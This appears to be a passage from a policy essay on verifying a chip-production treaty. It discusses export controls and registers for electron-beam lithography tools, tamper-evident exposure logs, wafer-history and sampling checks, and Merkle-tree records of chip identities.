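The exporting government decides each licence application, so a tool that meets the control thresholds can still be exported. Tongji University in Shanghai, for example, has a German machine that meets them. Governments also disagree about how strict to be. The Netherlands has its own control list for lithography and other chipmaking equipment (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). On 30 November 2026, the EU told Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade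 policy* (2026).

### Who makes the machines

Supply looks highly concentrated. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, written for Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that the Japanese companies JEOL and NuFlare made 91 per cent of electron-beam lithography tools and that Sweden's Mycronic made 97 per cent of laser tools. If these shares still held, a treaty body could get most of the sales records it needed from three companies.

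However, the data combine mask writers with wafer writers. NuFlare is known for mask writers, so its share is little evidence of who can supply a direct-write machine. The data are also from about 2021. Since then, Multibeam has started selling production machines in the United States, and developers in China and Russia have announced their own. The combined share of JEOL and NuFlare is therefore a better guide to where the older machines came from than to where a government would get a new one.

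### Registering the tools

A register of electron-beam tools would list each machine's owner, location, maximum wafer size and maximum beam current. Current is the most important of these because it limits how much the machine can write. The export-control entries don't cover current, so they treat a laboratory writer with a 200 nA beam the same as Mapper's planned machine, which would have had nearly 900 times the current.

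Universities own many of these machines, and inspecting them all would be expensive. Recording the current would also help with this problem. A single-beam writer at 200 nA needs about 22 hours for each layer of a 200 mm wafer, or 880 hours for 40 layers, so it would finish about eight wafers in a working year of 7,000 hours. If each wafer gave a dozen working 28 nm chips, the year's output would equal about 10 H100s, which is less than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty would allow without monitoring. The real figure would be lower, because the finest lines need a narrower beam with less current.

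A treaty body could therefore ask universities for a yearly declaration and reserve closer checks for machines with beam currents above about 1 µA. It would still need to list the smaller machines in case a government pooled them. A hundred of them could in theory make 1,000 H100-equivalents a year, although each wafer would have to travel between a fab and a laboratory 40 times.

The register should include mask writers too, because a government could use them to make secret masks. That would add more than 200 single-beam machines and perhaps a few dozen to a hundred multi-beam ones. Manufacturers' service records would help inspectors find machines built before the treaty, since owners need spare parts and repairs.

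Sales records would not include machines that a government builds for itself. A laboratory can also turn an electron microscope into a direct-write tool by adding electronics to steer the beam, but such a machine would take weeks to write each layer of a wafer. A faster machine built from leftover designs or parts would be more worrying. The Pentagon has already acted on that worry once, by pressing the Dutch government to keep Mapper's technology out of foreign hands.

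### Watching a machine at work

Inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on machines that owners declare idle, as nuclear inspectors do with containers. Seals are little use on a machine that runs every day, but a camera at its loading door could count how often wafers are loaded. The base-case machine in the earlier estimate writes 175 wafers a year with 40 layers each, so an operator would load a wafer 7,000 times a year. A research group that writes test patterns would load wafers far less often.

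A camera can't see what the beam draws. A packaging company could load only as many wafers as its lawful orders required and write forbidden patterns on a few of them. Inspectors would need a log of the patterns the beam writes to catch this.

The machine's computer could log each exposure by recording the time, the wafer's number and a hash of the pattern file, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone changes the file. If each entry also contained the hash of the entry before it, and inspectors regularly copied the latest hash, nobody could later alter an old entry without leaving a mismatch. Inspectors could check the patterns against filed designs by comparing hashes instead of rereading the layouts.

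The computer would have to hash the design file before preparing it for a particular wafer. The machine adjusts the pattern to fit distortions in the layers underneath, so its final instructions differ each time. They are also very large, and the machine Slot and colleagues designed would have sent about 12.5 terabytes a second to its beams. If the maker also wrote a different identity code on every chip, the log would have to treat the codes separately from the rest of the design.

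An operator could cheat by giving the logging computer a permitted file while another computer controlled the beams. On a machine like Mapper's, where light signals switch the beams, someone could replace the source of the signals and leave the log running normally.

Inspectors could check the log by measuring the electric charge that reaches the wafer. Exposing half of a 300 mm wafer at 100 µC/cm² takes about 35,000 µC, while exposing identity codes that cover a thousandth of it takes about 70 µC. If the log listed only identity codes but a meter on the wafer stage recorded 35,000 µC, the operator would have to explain the difference. The meter couldn't distinguish between two patterns that cover similar areas. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of check on a production machine.

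### Comparing wafers with exposures

Counting wafers doesn't require inspectors to know where the direct-write machine is. A wafer patterned on a hidden machine still comes back to the fab for etching, so the fab's etching machines process a layer that none of its scanners exposed.

In a large fab, plant-wide totals would probably not reveal the secret wafers. Suppose a fab makes 50,000 wafers a month with 40 exposures each, or 24 million exposures a year. The 7,000 layers from one base-case machine would be 0.03 per cent of that total. Fabs also strip and re-expose layers that come out badly. Redoing 1 per cent of layers would add 240,000 exposures, and a 3 per cent error in that figure would be enough to hide the 7,000 layers.

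The number of resist coats matches the number of exposures more closely than the number of etches does, because a fab recoats a wafer before each new exposure. Lin reports that two companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96 per cent of the machines that coat wafers for advanced scanners, so a treaty body might persuade them to fit counters. A fab could avoid the counters by coating its secret wafers on a separate, simpler machine.

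Inspectors would learn much more from records of individual wafers than from totals. Fabs normally mark each wafer with a number, and their software records every step the wafer goes through. A normal 28 nm wafer would have about 40 scanner exposures in its history. One written entirely by electron beam would have none, so it would stand out however many other wafers the fab made.

Since the fab runs that software, inspectors would need their own readers on the scanners and etching machines. A government might still put the same number on two wafers and send one to the scanners and the other to the electron beam, though inspectors might catch this by comparing the times of the readings. Mixed production is harder to catch because only a few exposures are missing, or none if the fab exposes the same coat of resist to both light and electrons.

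### Comparing sampled chips with filed designs

Random sampling also becomes harder as a fab's output grows. If 175 of a fab's 600,000 wafers a year were secret, inspectors would have to draw about 10,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. In a fab that made 10,000 wafers a year, with the same number of secret wafers, they would need only about 170. Sampling is therefore more useful in small fabs, or after a wafer's history has raised suspicion.

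Checking a chip thoroughly is slow because an electron microscope, like a direct-write tool, works point by point. An 850 mm² processor has 8.5 trillion 10 nm pixels per layer. At an illustrative speed of 10 million pixels a second, imaging one layer would take about ten days, and imaging 40 layers would take more than a year. Inspectors could use faster microscopes or image small blocks chosen at random. Imaging one per cent of a layer would take less than two and a half hours. That sample would be enough to recognise a different processor but could easily miss a few altered vias.

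Export law could make it harder for inspectors to bring their own electron microscopes. US export control entry 3B903 covers those designed for recovering chip designs, with features such as a stage accurate to better than 30 nm and images of more than 200 million pixels. The control applies worldwide, so a treaty body might need a licence or an exemption to take an American microscope abroad. The entry excludes microscopes that accept standard wafer carriers. The fab might already have one that inspectors could use, but they would have to trust its owner not to tamper with the images.

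No study appears to show that inspectors can recognise a direct-written layer on a finished chip without comparing it with a file. The fab strips off the resist after each layer, and the etched material that remains is the same whether light or electrons exposed the resist. Looking for electron damage is unpromising, because low-dose tests in the 1980s found none in the transistors.

Small errors in position are more promising. Mapper's machine left a seam every 2 µm, where lines could shift by up to about 15 nm. Inspectors might detect jumps at that regular interval. They could also look for defects that recur in every field, which point to a flawed mask. But a wafer with no repeated defects may have been made with clean masks, and an operator could soften the seams, as Mapper's software did. A laboratory would have to test each sign on chips of known origin from several kinds of machine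 before a treaty relied on it.

### Fixing the record of chip identities

Inspectors could also work backwards from the chips they find in data centres. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*, Cankaya proposes that TSMC protect its production records against later changes. TSMC probably gives each chip an electronic identity, which manufacturers typically burn into tiny fuses when they test the wafer. An inspector can read this identity through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package.

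A blown fuse can't be restored. Someone could spoil an identity by blowing more fuses, but to change it freely they would have to open the package and rebuild part of the circuit with a focused ion beam. Cankaya argues that a laboratory could probably detect this, for example from traces of the acids used to open the package, but he found no published work that demonstrates it. He is confident that TSMC has kept an archive of the identities, which is a reasonable inference because a chipmaker needs such data to trace faults.

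Under the proposal, TSMC would arrange the identities in a Merkle tree. It would hash each identity, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash remained. It would publish only that last hash and update it with each new batch. If an employee later deleted or changed a single identity, the recalculated hash would no longer match the published one. To prove that a chip was in the record, TSMC would need to reveal only the hashes along its branch, about 24 for a record of 10 million chips.

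Web browsers already rely on Merkle trees to check website certificates. The method is inexpensive and keeps production figures private. Cankaya wants TSMC to start using it soon because a record is more believable if it is older than the dispute it has to settle. A treaty body could also use a Merkle tree for the pattern logs of direct-write machines.

For chips made without masks, the record would mainly serve as a list of lawful chips. A processor from a secret line would not be on it, so inspectors who found one in a data centre would know that something was wrong, however the maker had patterned it. But every declared fab, including those of SMIC, Samsung and Intel, would have to keep such a record. Otherwise, an unlisted chip could have come from a declared fab that kept none.

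A secret fab could also burn a genuine chip's identity into its own product. Inspectors would notice if they found both chips, or if the identity belonged to a 5 nm Nvidia processor and the chip they were inspecting was an unfamiliar 28 nm one.

The more basic weakness is that a published hash can't show that the record was complete, only that nobody has changed it since. Cankaya considers this in a footnote and calls the threat "somewhat contrived", because someone would have had to make unregistered chips before governments had much reason to want them. That is persuasive for chips that TSMC has already made, but much less so for chips made after a treaty takes effect, when a government would have a strong reason to leave some out of the record.

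### Trade secrets and undeclared fabs

Chipmakers would resist many of these checks because layouts and manufacturing steps are among their most valuable secrets. They have reason to fear leaks. Cankaya recounts that in August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people accused of stealing secrets of TSMC's 2 nm process, and investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from TSMC's screens. International inspectors with access to the same screens would add to the risk. Hashes would limit what most inspectors see, but someone would still have to read each design once to decide whether the treaty allows it.

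SecureFoundry's defence customers would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors read a log of the patterns it writes, but a full exemption for military sites would leave out one of the few multi-beam wafer writers known to exist. It might be better for inspectors to count the wafers there and measure the charge the beams deliver, without recording any patterns. That would limit how many chips the site could make in secret, even if inspectors never learned what the chips were.

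Checks inside fabs would not help with a fab that a government had never declared. Searching for its electron-beam machine would be a poor way to find it, because one small machine may be enough and the government might have built it. The fab's other equipment is harder to hide from suppliers, because a working fab needs deposition, etching and coating machines together, and by Lin's figures Applied Materials and Lam Research made 91 per cent of plasma deposition tools. Tracking these purchases would help less in China, where AMEC already makes etching machines good enough for some steps at 7 and 5 nm. A fab there could obtain 28 nm equipment without leaving an export record, and inspectors might learn of the fab only from chips that matched no manufacturer's list.
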